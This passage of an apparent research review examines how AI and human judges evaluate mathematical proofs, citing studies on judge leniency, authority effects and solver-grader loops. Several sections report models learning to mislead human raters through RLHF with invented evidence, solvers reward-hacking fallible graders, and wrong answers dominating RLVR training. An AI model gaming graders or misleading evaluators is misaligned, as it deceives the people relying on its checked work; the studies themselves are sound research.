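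One of their results suggests the opposite. They compared the usual format, in which the answer and explanation are separate, with a single response that combined them. On a scale from 0 to 1, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 in the usual format and by 0.20 to 0.23 in the combined one. A proof always resembles the combined format, since its claim and support are the same piece of writing.

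### Model judges and experts on university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model judges on proofs. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training marked the proofs from 0 to 1, and a mark of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. The experts were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution. The model judges marked the same proofs using a rubric for each problem.

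The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges. Gonzalez and colleagues report the pass rates, all three false acceptance rates and DeepSeek-V3's false rejection rate. The other figures follow from these by arithmetic and the formulas for d′ and c.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False acceptance | False rejection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 1.3 | −1.3 |
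| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.4 | −0.4 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate came closest to the experts' because its errors largely cancelled out. In every 100 submissions, it passed about 13 wrong proofs and failed about 8 correct ones, so its pass rate was only a few points too high. Matching the human pass rate is therefore a poor test of a judge's accuracy.

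Llama 4 Maverick accepted nearly twice as many wrong proofs as DeepSeek-V3, but it was estimated to be only slightly worse at telling correct proofs from wrong ones. The two models differ mostly in their threshold for accepting a proof.

A negative c can be appropriate when most submissions are correct. If two-thirds are correct and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c for a judge with a d′ of 1.4 is about −0.5, close to DeepSeek-V3's value. If only 20% were correct, the best c would be about +1. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false acceptance rate of the seven judges, but if its error rates stayed the same when only 20% of submissions were correct, fewer than 40% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

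Some of these false acceptances come from small differences in score. If an expert gives a proof 0.75 and a judge gives it 0.9, they disagree about whether it passes but may agree about most of it. Gonzalez and colleagues found many proofs in analysis (the theory behind calculus) that scored 0.75 because they were plausible and well organised but had a subtle, fatal gap. A lenient threshold matters most for these proofs. The judges in this comparison are older than today's best models, so the error rates are out of date.

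#### When the same judge looks both lenient and harsh

The judges' bias varied by subject. In combinatorics (counting and arrangements), Llama 4 Maverick marked proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max marked them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis (calculus with complex numbers), DeepSeek-V3 marked 0.14 lower than the experts, although it marked up to 0.20 higher than them in other subjects. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept implicit steps in standard complex analysis calculations, while models penalise proofs that don't write them out. This explanation is plausible and resembles the over-strictness that Kong and colleagues found, but it is an interpretation of the marks that nobody tested by adding or removing those steps.

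The mix of proofs may explain part of the pattern, since the models that wrote them did very well in complex analysis and badly in combinatorics. A judge with DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates in every subject would report a pass rate 24 points too high where 30% of the proofs are correct, because there are many wrong proofs to accept. Where 95% are correct, its pass rate would be 10 points too low, because nearly all of its possible errors are false rejections. At about 76% correct, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the judge would appear unbiased. The false acceptance and false rejection rates within each subject are needed to tell whether judges apply different standards to different subjects.

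Formatting had a small influence on some judges. The judgments of Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick had weak positive correlations, of about 0.17 and 0.16, with how densely a proof used LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such correlation. The correlations for Qwen and Llama explain less than 3% of the variation, so formatting can't be the main reason those two judges accepted wrong proofs.

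### Sophisticated frameworks with a missing condition

ProofGrader's errors are the closest match to the worry about unfamiliar methods. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes this judge, which marks proofs out of 7. OpenAI's o3 marks each proof five times, using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the final mark is the median. The developers inspected by hand 50 proofs on which at least two of the five marks differed from the experts' mark by 2 or more points.

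They found that ProofGrader tended to reward polished frameworks, such as coordinate systems, height functions and custom transformations, without verifying the conditions that make them valid. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to Problem 5 of the 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematical Olympiad used an elaborate argument based on a height function, which assigns a number to each object to put them in order. The argument was valid only if certain paths did not cross and the resulting order was consistent, and Gemini checked neither. ProofGrader gave the solution substantially more credit than it deserved.

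The missing check is serious because there may not be any heights that fit a rule for comparing them. If the rule places A above B, B above C and C above A, no numbers can satisfy it, and any conclusion drawn from the supposed heights is unsupported. A reader can find every later step reasonable and never notice that the heights may not exist.

Problem B5 from the 2022 Putnam shows how much a reference solution can help. A proof by o3 relied on log-concavity, the property that the square of each term in a sequence is at least the product of its neighbours. When o3 graded its own proof with a reference solution and marking scheme, it identified that the inequality fails in some of the cases the proof has to cover, and gave 1 point out of 7. Without them, it judged the proof essentially correct and gave 7.

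The developers then looked at the 20 proofs on which these two ways of marking differed most. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation concealed a fundamental logical error. It is hard to say how much the sophistication contributed, because many wrong proofs by language models look sophisticated whether or not they fool anyone. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* compares the style of two proofs only when both are correct, partly because models that can't solve a problem often write something elegant and wrong. Measuring the effect of sophistication would also require knowing how often judges caught the error in equally sophisticated proofs.

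A sophisticated argument can still use familiar tools. Height functions and coordinates are ordinary ones that surely appeared many times in o3's training data. ProofGrader may have erred by recognising the framework and treating its conditions as met, much as Voevodsky said mathematicians do with arguments that resemble ones they trust.

### Telling a judge to accept other methods

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, the ProofGrader paper, also compares two instructions for judging proofs that depart from the marking scheme. The flexible instruction lets the judge give equivalent credit for valid alternative approaches, while the strict one tells it to penalise any deviation. Each judge had the same reference solution and marking scheme in both cases.

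| Judge | Instruction | Average error in points | Average mark minus expert mark | Agreement with experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| o3 | Strict | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flexible | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strict | 1.23 | +0.32 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | Flexible | 1.37 | +0.76 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | Strict | 1.27 | +0.40 | 0.44 |

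The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the judge ranks the proofs of each problem in the same order as the experts do.

The strict instruction lowered the marks of all three judges by about a third of a point. o3's average mark had been almost exactly right, so its marks became too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had been marking too high, so they became more accurate. On this evidence, a weaker judge that is allowed to credit other methods will also credit more wrong work.

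However, all three judges ranked proofs slightly worse under the strict instruction. Penalising every deviation seems to have corrected the weaker judges' average mark by lowering the marks of some good proofs along with the bad ones. This is equivalent to raising the threshold for a yes-or-no verdict, and it may have made the judges slightly worse at telling good proofs from bad. The differences in ranking are small and could be noise, with only three proofs per problem, but they are a reason to control generosity without penalising unusual methods.

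### Why judges are not simply lenient

Of the 435 proofs that experts had marked, ProofGrader was too generous by more than one point on 10.8% (about 47) and too harsh by more than one point on 12.2% (about 53). Its harsh errors included taking marks off for a false start that the prover had abandoned before finding a correct proof, penalising one flaw twice, and treating a long chain of reasoning as unjustified because of one mislabelled point. Most of its harsh errors had little to do with unfamiliar methods.

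This balance depended on the reference solution and marking scheme. o3's average mark almost matched the experts' when it had both, but was 0.9 points too high when it had neither. Without them, the average marks from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were 1.5 and 2.6 points too high. An open conjecture has no reference solution, so the results without one are closer to the situation in which unfamiliar arguments matter most. These results come from 2025 models marking competition problems, and a current judge would probably do better.

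Without the reference material, o3 was worse at telling good proofs from poor ones. It gave 1.7 points more to poor proofs, those that earned 0 to 2 points, and 0.8 points less to good proofs, those that earned 5 to 7, so its marks for the two groups moved closer together.

The developers also found that o3's extra leniency was concentrated on problems it couldn't solve itself. This is consistent with a judge being more lenient toward arguments it can't reconstruct. But most proofs for those problems will also be poor, and o3 was lenient toward poor proofs in general, so the two findings may have the same cause.

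The same model can also give different verdicts on the same step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave 24 models a range of tasks in simple formal languages, so that a program could check whether each step was valid. Models often wrote proofs that contained a local error, then rejected the same inference when they saw it on its own. They also commonly gave explanations that contradicted themselves and changed their verdicts partway through an answer.

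These languages leave almost no room for persuasive wording, so rhetoric and polish cannot fully explain why models miss errors they are able to recognise. The result also casts doubt on whether a model has one fixed standard of correctness that a developer could raise or lower. If a judge has the same weakness as a prover, showing it a doubtful step in isolation could work better than telling it to be stricter about the whole proof.

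### Varying unfamiliarity by itself

The experiments above change the explanation, the judge's instructions or the reference material. None keeps a proof's logic fixed and changes only how familiar it looks, so they can't show whether unfamiliarity makes a judge more lenient, makes it stricter, or only makes errors harder to see.

Researchers could adapt JUPE's design to test how unfamiliar vocabulary affects a judge. They would rewrite a set of correct proofs and a set of wrong ones in unfamiliar vocabulary without altering any step, as in the version of the last-digit proof that used the term "generated" digits. A judge would then mark the original and rewritten versions in separate sessions. If it accepted more of both the correct and the wrong proofs after rewriting, unfamiliarity would have lowered its threshold, as plausible explanations did in JUPE. If it accepted fewer of both, unfamiliarity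 would have acted more like a borrowed explanation. If it accepted fewer correct proofs and more wrong ones, it would have become worse at telling them apart.

Such a test would need roughly 290 wrong proofs in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 20% to 30%, if each style used different proofs. Using the same proofs in both styles would probably reduce that number, since some proofs are easy or hard to judge whatever their wording.

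Rewriting may also add an error or accidentally repair one. The formal languages that Arkoudas and Batzoglou used offer a way to avoid this. Their main language is small enough to explain in a short prompt, so researchers could rename its symbols and rules and use a program to confirm that the validity of each step hadn't changed.

This would test the effect of unfamiliar notation but not of unfamiliar methods. Rewording Euclid's proof cannot turn it into Furstenberg's, because the two have different steps. To compare methods, researchers would need separate proofs of the same theorem, and an unfamiliar proof might be harder to judge simply because it is longer or leaves out more. They could match the proofs for length and detail, but they would also have to establish which methods are familiar to each judge, since this may vary between models.

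## How human readers respond to confident or unfamiliar arguments

Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs. They filled many of the gaps with informal arguments or examples, as well as strict deduction. An example can quickly expose a false step, as 177 does in the last-digit proof. But a reader has to understand the terms well enough to construct one, and that may be the main difficulty with an unfamiliar argument.

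Mathematicians also rely on each other. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 118 of them, and 72% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal published it. But a published result isn't necessarily accepted. Greiffenhagen (2023), who studied how mathematical peer review checks correctness, concludes that results win acceptance if they hold up over time and other mathematicians use them.

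### A famous author's name

*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports three online experiments on whether an expert's name makes an argument more convincing. Participants rated how persuasive they found each of three arguments, from 0 to 100. For each argument, about half of the participants, chosen at random, saw who had written it.

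One argument, by the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, supports the unproved claim that the digits of π include a million sevens in a row, on the grounds that the digits seem to behave randomly. Another was a picture that J. E. Littlewood offered as the only proof needed for a theorem about applying an increasing function over and over. The last was a formal proof. The first and third experiments used a textbook proof that applies Euclid's argument to limit the size of the nth prime, and the second used a harder proof by George Pólya.

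The table gives the average rating without the author's name, then with it.

| Experiment and readers | Gowers's argument | Littlewood's picture | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 190 mathematicians | 35.8 → 45.9 | 36.1 → 53.4 | 82.2 → 80.3 |
| 1: 194 undergraduates | 46.1 → 50.8 | 40.8 → 34.3 | 74.1 → 75.0 |
| 2: 71 mathematicians | 27.8 → 40.0 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 78.7 → 78.7 |
| 3: 214 mathematicians | 24.2 → 35.8 | 36.2 → 47.6 | 90.4 → 83.9 |

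Seeing the name raised mathematicians' ratings by 10 to 12 points for Gowers's argument and 11 to 24 for Littlewood's picture, but had no detectable effect on their ratings of the formal proofs. The evidence that it had no effect for Pólya's proof is weak. Only 60 mathematicians rated that proof, and the 95% interval for the difference extends about 16 points in each direction, so an effect as large as the one for Gowers could have gone unnoticed. The textbook results rule out a large increase more convincingly, but a textbook has less prestige than a famous mathematician.

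The undergraduates did not rate Littlewood's picture higher when they knew it was his. Many commented that a picture is not a proof, and some said their lecturers had taught them this. The mathematicians more often discussed how easily they could turn the picture into a proof. The students' firm rule against pictures seems to have protected them from the influence of Littlewood's fame, but it also led them to dismiss an argument that he considered complete.

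Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that an author's name influences readers only if they are still uncertain after reading the argument, so someone who has confirmed every step has no use for the author's reputation. This explanation predicts that names also matter for formal proofs that readers find too hard to follow or have no time to study. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos did not test this prediction, although it is the one most relevant to unfamiliar arguments.

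None of the arguments contained a planted error, so the experiments can't show whether a famous name makes readers miss mistakes. Trusting a name can also be reasonable, because good mathematicians are right more often. The name raises p, the share of arguments that are correct, and a higher p justifies a lower threshold. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 2, considers both kinds of error equally bad, and expects half of unknown authors' arguments to be correct but 90% of a trusted author's. The best threshold c is 0 for the unknown authors and about −1.1 for the trusted one.

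At that lower threshold, the reader accepts about 54% of the trusted author's wrong arguments, compared with 16% of an unknown author's. The policy still works well on average, since about 94% of what the reader accepts from the trusted author is correct, but it gives little protection against that author's mistakes. Voevodsky thought one of his own errors had gone unnoticed because of his reputation, and the same could happen with an AI system that has a long record of correct proofs.

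One mathematician in the experiments explained that readers trust a reputable author because they assume the author would tell them about any evidence against the claim. That assumption may be safe with Gowers, who said openly that his argument was not a proof, but it is much less safe with a prover that developers have rewarded for getting its proofs accepted.

### The same proof from a colleague or a student

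The author of a proof with gaps seems to affect how mathematicians judge it, even when the mathematics is elementary. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, interviewed nine mathematicians at one American university. The interviewers showed the mathematicians three short proofs with small pieces missing and said a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture. Later they showed the mathematicians the same proofs and said a student had written them.

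One of the theorems is that if n² + 1 is a prime greater than 5, then n ends in 0, 4 or 6. The proof is that n must be even, and it can't end in 2 or 8 because n² + 1 would then end in 5. A mathematician can easily fill any small gap in this argument. Most of those interviewed accepted the proofs when they thought a colleague had written them, but were more critical when they thought a student had. One said she read the colleague's version assuming it would be "correct and good".

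This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authority. The colleague's version always came first, and only the student's version needed a mark out of ten. Teachers also have a good reason to demand more from students, who write proofs to show that they understand each step. A teacher can be certain that a proof works and still deduct marks for a missing line.

The interviews in Weber's study suggest that reputation also affects how hard readers work to follow a proof. Six of the eight mathematicians said that the author would influence how they read a proof. One said that he would work hard to justify every step in a proof by a mathematician friend who was fairly sure of it, but with a student's proof would be "less inclined to work through things that strike me as odd". He would give the friend's proof more time but hold it to the same standard, which is the safest of the forms of leniency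 described earlier. But the student gets less time, even though someone still learning the conventions may well write a correct step in an odd way. Heegner's readers gave up on his proof in much the same way.

Referees are divided about how much their trust in an author affects their judgment of a proof. Mejía-Ramos and Weber asked 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience whether they agreed that it is not uncommon for them to be very confident in a submitted proof because a source they trust wrote it. 39% agreed and 41% disagreed.

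### Different standards for the same proof

Readers may also disagree when they know nothing about the author. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call it valid.

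The researchers then gave those who had accepted the proof a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds, so they had probably set a lower threshold and considered the gap acceptable rather than overlooked it. Pointing out a gap is therefore not always enough to make a lenient reader reject a proof. A critic may have to show that the missing step is false, as with the last-digit proof.

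Readers who called the proof invalid were more confident than those who called it valid. This makes sense because a reader needs only one fault to reject a proof, but can't be sure of having missed none when accepting it. A panel that gives more weight to confident members could therefore become stricter without anyone intending it.

The closest evidence on unusual kinds of proof comes from *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), in which 94 mathematicians judged whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods, but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted the computer-assisted argument and 39% accepted the visual one.

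The mathematicians knew that these two arguments, a picture and a computer calculation, were atypical and that colleagues might judge them differently. That is a healthier response than assuming that a strange argument must be right or must be wrong. However, every mathematician recognises that such arguments are unusual. A proof can also have a conventional form but use a framework that its readers have never learned, and any doubts they had would then be about whether the steps are correct.

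In 2002, Eric Knuth asked secondary teachers to compare several arguments, as Inglis and Mejia-Ramos recount. The teachers gave their highest ratings to arguments that used specific examples or pictures, and to those whose terms and methods they already knew. This suggests that unfamiliarity makes an argument less persuasive, at least to teachers, and would tend to make readers reject correct arguments rather than accept wrong ones. But the familiar arguments may also have been clearer or easier, which could explain their higher ratings.

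### Equations that mean nothing

Technical material can impress people who cannot judge it. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that researchers in his new field were too much in awe of mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who had a postgraduate degree and said they had experience reading research reports. Each participant read the abstracts of two real papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

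For each participant, one of the two abstracts ended with an extra sentence that gave an equation for a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects". Eriksson adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. The table gives the average advantage of the abstract with the equation.

| Participant's degree | Number | Advantage in points |
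|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall effect is modest, a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. It is clear only in the humanities and social science group and the "other" group. For mathematics, science and technology, the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +3 points, so a large benefit from the equation is unlikely. Only sixteen people had medical degrees, which is too few to say much about medicine.

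General research experience did not protect people from the effect, which was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Mathematical training may have helped participants see that the equation was meaningless, but Eriksson did not assign people to degrees, so the groups could differ in other ways. He cites a similar experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but equally or less satisfying to neuroscientists.

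In *Blinded with science*, Tal and Wansink (2014) reported a related finding, that trivial graphs and formulas make advertisements more persuasive and increase belief in the product. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen tried to replicate this in 2018 and could not. Their failure doesn't directly contradict Eriksson, who used research abstracts and a different measure, but it is a reason not to assume that technical decoration always impresses lay readers.

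Presentation can influence mathematicians too. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, found that both research mathematicians and successful undergraduates considered a picture significantly more persuasive when text described it. They suggest that the description makes readers worry less about relying on a picture. The text may also have helped some readers see what the picture was supposed to show, which would be a good reason to find it more persuasive.

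Weber describes earlier research in which trainee teachers judged proofs partly by their format and considered some proofs unacceptable when they were written in paragraph form.

The nonsense equation resembles the disguised last-digit proof, where a true remark about powers of 7 seemed to support an unrelated step. Eriksson's results suggest that the disguise would work best on people who don't know the mathematics it borrows. That could include specialists reading outside their own area, since most mathematicians have never studied most of mathematics. Mathematicians may still be more cautious than Eriksson's participants, since most of those who couldn't follow Mochizuki's claimed proof withheld judgement instead of being impressed.

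### Answers that people have rewarded

The studies described so far used arguments that humans had written or adapted but not optimised to win approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer does optimise for approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually by using a second model to predict those ratings.

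"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports an experiment in which people had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. It compared answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After the training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by about 18 on programming problems. The models had become better at convincing people but not at the tasks, although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone.

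On the reading questions, models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. The harder-to-read programs are the closest these results come to showing that unfamiliarity hides errors, but a program can be hard to read without using an unfamiliar method. The models are now old, the evaluators were short of time, and neither task was a mathematical proof, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a referee would accept a wrong proof today.

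Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems out-persuaded human experts. The researchers measured persuasion, not whether people could find an error in an argument. True statements can also change minds, and people who change their minds have not necessarily checked any reasoning.

These experiments differ in what the researchers changed, but they are easy to confuse because people in all of them respond to features other than correctness.

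| Study | What differed between conditions | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Inglis and Mejia-Ramos | Authority: the author's name | How persuasive an argument was |
| Davies and colleagues | Authority: a colleague or a student as author | Whether a proof was correct |
| Eriksson | Technical appearance: an irrelevant equation | The quality of research |
| Weber and Czocher | The kind of argument, including unusual kinds | Whether it counted as a proof |
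| Wen and colleagues | Training on human approval | Whether an answer was correct |

None of these studies varied how confidently the author wrote while keeping everything else the same, though Inglis and colleagues did ask readers how confident they were in their own verdicts. None rewrote a proof in unfamiliar terms without changing its logic. Only Wen and colleagues measured how much more often people accepted wrong answers.

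### When good writing stops being a sign of good mathematics

Referees have long used the quality of the writing as a clue to the quality of the mathematics. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says, because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

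Referees can no longer use writing quality to judge whether a proof is correct if AI systems write correct and wrong proofs equally well. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of submissions are correct, and 80% of correct proofs but only 20% of wrong ones are well written. Good writing then multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by four, so a well-written proof has a 50% chance of being correct and a badly written one about 6%. Now suppose AI systems write the proofs, and 95% are well written whether or not they are correct. Every submission then has a 20% chance of being correct, but a referee who still relies on writing quality would give the well-written ones a 50% chance.

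The same referee will also be too pessimistic about badly written proofs. About 6% of these proofs used to be correct, and now 20% are, so rejecting one is more likely to discard a correct proof. Now that writing quality is a less reliable sign of correctness, relying on it can cause false rejections as well as the false acceptances that Tao warns about.

Something like this may have happened with the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague had found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved. He tried to read the paper and found it unintelligible. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

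This is a second-hand report of one unnamed mathematician's reaction. He had at least tried to read the paper, and he did not say the proof was wrong. Other reactions that Lee quotes range from calling the release the most significant moment in mathematical history to comparing it to a pile of excrement. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol for its opinion, it dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That verdict is weak evidence against the result, because a model judge can reject an unfamiliar argument as confidently as it can accept a wrong one.

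Tao's remark and the editor's reaction are easier to reconcile if fluency and organisation are separate parts of good writing. A language model can use fluent sentences and correct terminology throughout a paper that is badly organised for a human reader. Tao considers emphasising the wrong things a sign of a poor mathematician, and some AI solutions in the second round of First Proof did this by hurrying through the hardest steps. This fault would still be useful evidence of an error if it were more common in wrong AI proofs than in correct ones. If it is equally common in both, a referee can infer from it only that a model probably wrote the proof.

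An editor can reasonably refuse to publish a paper that nobody can read, even if its theorem is true. Lee asks who should do the work of making sense of such papers. An editor who rejects one gives the same answer that O'Neil gave about Mochizuki, which is that the person who claims a proof has to convince the readers. The refusal becomes a mistake only if someone treats it as evidence that the theorem is false. This mathematician knew the problem well and wanted to see it solved but still gave up on the paper, which shows that human experts aren't automatically lenient toward unfamiliar arguments.

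## What happens when a system is optimised against a fallible checker

Many AI proof systems automate the exchange between a referee and an author. One copy of a model, the solver, writes a proof, another copy grades it and lists its faults, and the solver revises until the grader accepts the proof. This optimises the proof against the grader more strongly than independent retries do, because the solver builds each draft on the last one and uses the grader's comments to decide what to change.

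### Revising until the grader is satisfied

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways revision can fail. In a "cognitive plateau", the solver can't fix the faults the grader lists, and its marks stop improving. In a "cognitive well", revision settles on a wrong proof that the grader grades as basically correct.

The solver works on the faults that the grader reports, and nothing prompts it to fix one that the grader missed. Repeated revision can therefore remove the visible faults from a wrong proof and leave the one that makes it wrong. Suppose a strict verifier accepts 5% of wrong first drafts, and each revision raises a wrong proof's score by half a standard deviation. The verifier would then accept about 13% of second drafts, 26% of third drafts and 44% of fourth drafts. If the solver wrote a new proof each time instead, the verifier would still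 accept only 5% of the wrong ones.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a system that returns a proof only after its grader has passed the proof five times in a row. In 2025, Luong and colleagues tested the system on their benchmark of 30 hard olympiad-style problems. According to Dang and colleagues, the system's grader gave a solution full marks five times in a row on 28 of the problems. A separate grader with a reference solution judged most of those solutions completely wrong.

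Dang and colleagues did their own single run of the same system and found only one such case. On 15 of the 30 problems, the system never produced a proof that passed five times in a row. Of its proofs for the other 15 problems, the separate grader gave full marks to 14 and zero to one.

The two results may be closer than they look. Luong and colleagues allowed up to 100 parallel runs per problem, and the rerun probably used far fewer, since its cost had to be extrapolated to 100. With more attempts, some of the 15 unfinished problems might have yielded a wrong proof that was accepted. Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that their automated grader misses some false acceptances. In the earlier test, human experts gave the system only 24% of the marks.

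Dang and colleagues found one wrong proof, and oddly, the solver had stated in it that the solution was incomplete. The problem was to find all functions with a certain property. The solver listed two results it had proved and named the step it could not prove. When given this text 20 more times, the system's grader passed it 6 times. With the admission deleted, the grader passed it 0 times out of 20. The grader had apparently checked whether the two partial results were true, not whether they solved the problem.

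Dang and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, although the text states its gap openly. A clearer instruction to the grader might well close this particular loophole. Requiring five passes protects against it less than one might expect. A text that passes 30% of the time has only a 0.24% chance of passing five times in a row, but the chance of this happening at least once in 100 such tries is about 22%.

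Their own system can also get stuck on a wrong solution. When they removed the stage that tests doubtful claims separately, leaving only the cycle of grading and revision, the grader gave 6 out of 7 to a completely wrong solution, and the system never found a better one.

### Why a strict grader can be better inside a pipeline

Dang and colleagues compared graders on 1,000 AI-written solutions that people had marked out of 7. A mark of 6 or more counted as a pass. The lenient grader came with the benchmark and had a reference solution. The strict grader had no reference solution, but one version of it could read three of the system's own attempts at the same problem. The last two columns apply the formulas for discrimination and threshold to the error rates.

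| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection | Same mark band as people | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Strict, with three attempts to read | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Lenient, with a reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Of the three graders, the strict one agrees least with people. Dang and colleagues still prefer it inside their pipeline because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, whereas a false rejection sends the solver back for another round, which often improves the proof. If time runs out, the pipeline returns its best attempt anyway.

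Suppose 20% of a solver's attempts at a problem are correct, the attempts are independent, and the pipeline stops at the first one that passes. With the strict grader, the solver needs 3.5 attempts on average, and the proof it returns is correct 52% of the time. The lenient grader reduces the average to 2.3 attempts, but the proof is then correct 43% of the time. The actual pipeline is stricter, since it stops early only when a proof gets full marks in three separate gradings.

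Agreement with human marks also rewards a grader for distinguishing between low marks, which the pipeline hardly needs. A grader that can't solve the problem can notice a gap but can't tell how much work it would take to fill, so it has little basis for choosing between 0 and 2 marks. When Dang and colleagues merged the two lowest mark bands, the strict grader's deficit against the lenient one shrank from 31 points to 20.

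The comparison doesn't show that strictness is better than discrimination, the ability to tell correct proofs from wrong ones. The lenient grader discriminates better than the strict one, as expected, since it has a reference solution. If its threshold were raised until it accepted only 17.2% of wrong proofs, it would reject about 14% of correct ones. It would then reject fewer correct proofs than the strict grader without accepting more wrong ones. The version that reads three attempts has almost the same discrimination and needs no reference solution, but Dang and colleagues found it less useful in the pipeline than the plain strict grader, apparently because it accepts more wrong proofs. This finding is tentative because they tested only 30 problems.

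### How wrong answers can take over during training

Training affects every proof the model writes afterwards, whereas revision only improves one proof's chances with the grader. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to the same question and a verifier gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

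Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what happens when the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Each answer then belongs to one of three groups:

- G, the correct answers
- H, the wrong answers that the verifier accepts
- N, the answers that it rejects

Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The verifier stays fixed, and training continuously moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises p fastest. So p never falls, but q can rise or fall.

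For each group, let s be the direction in which the parameters should move to make that group more likely as fast as possible (formally, the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability). The wrong share q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, "leakage", measures whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. It can be positive or negative. Moya and colleagues call the second term "hack bias". Accepted wrong answers influence training in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so this term is never negative, and it grows with q.

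The simplest case has one answer in each group and a separate parameter θ for each answer. The probability of an answer is e^θ divided by the sum of e^θ over all three, a rule called softmax. With the parameters in the order G, H, N,

- s_H − s_G = (−1, 1, 0)
- s_G − s_N = (1, 0, −1)

The product of these two vectors is −1 and the squared length of the first is 2, so the condition becomes −1 + 2q > 0, or q > ½. Wrong answers gain on correct ones if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers.

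Suppose a model initially gives the correct answer 10% of the time, the accepted wrong answer 15% of the time and the rejected answer 75% of the time. Solving the equations shows how these rates change during training.

| Answers accepted | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| 47% | 17% | 30% | 64% |
| 82% | 23% | 59% | 71% |
| 99% | 13% | 86% | 87% |
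| 99.8% | 6% | 94% | 94% |

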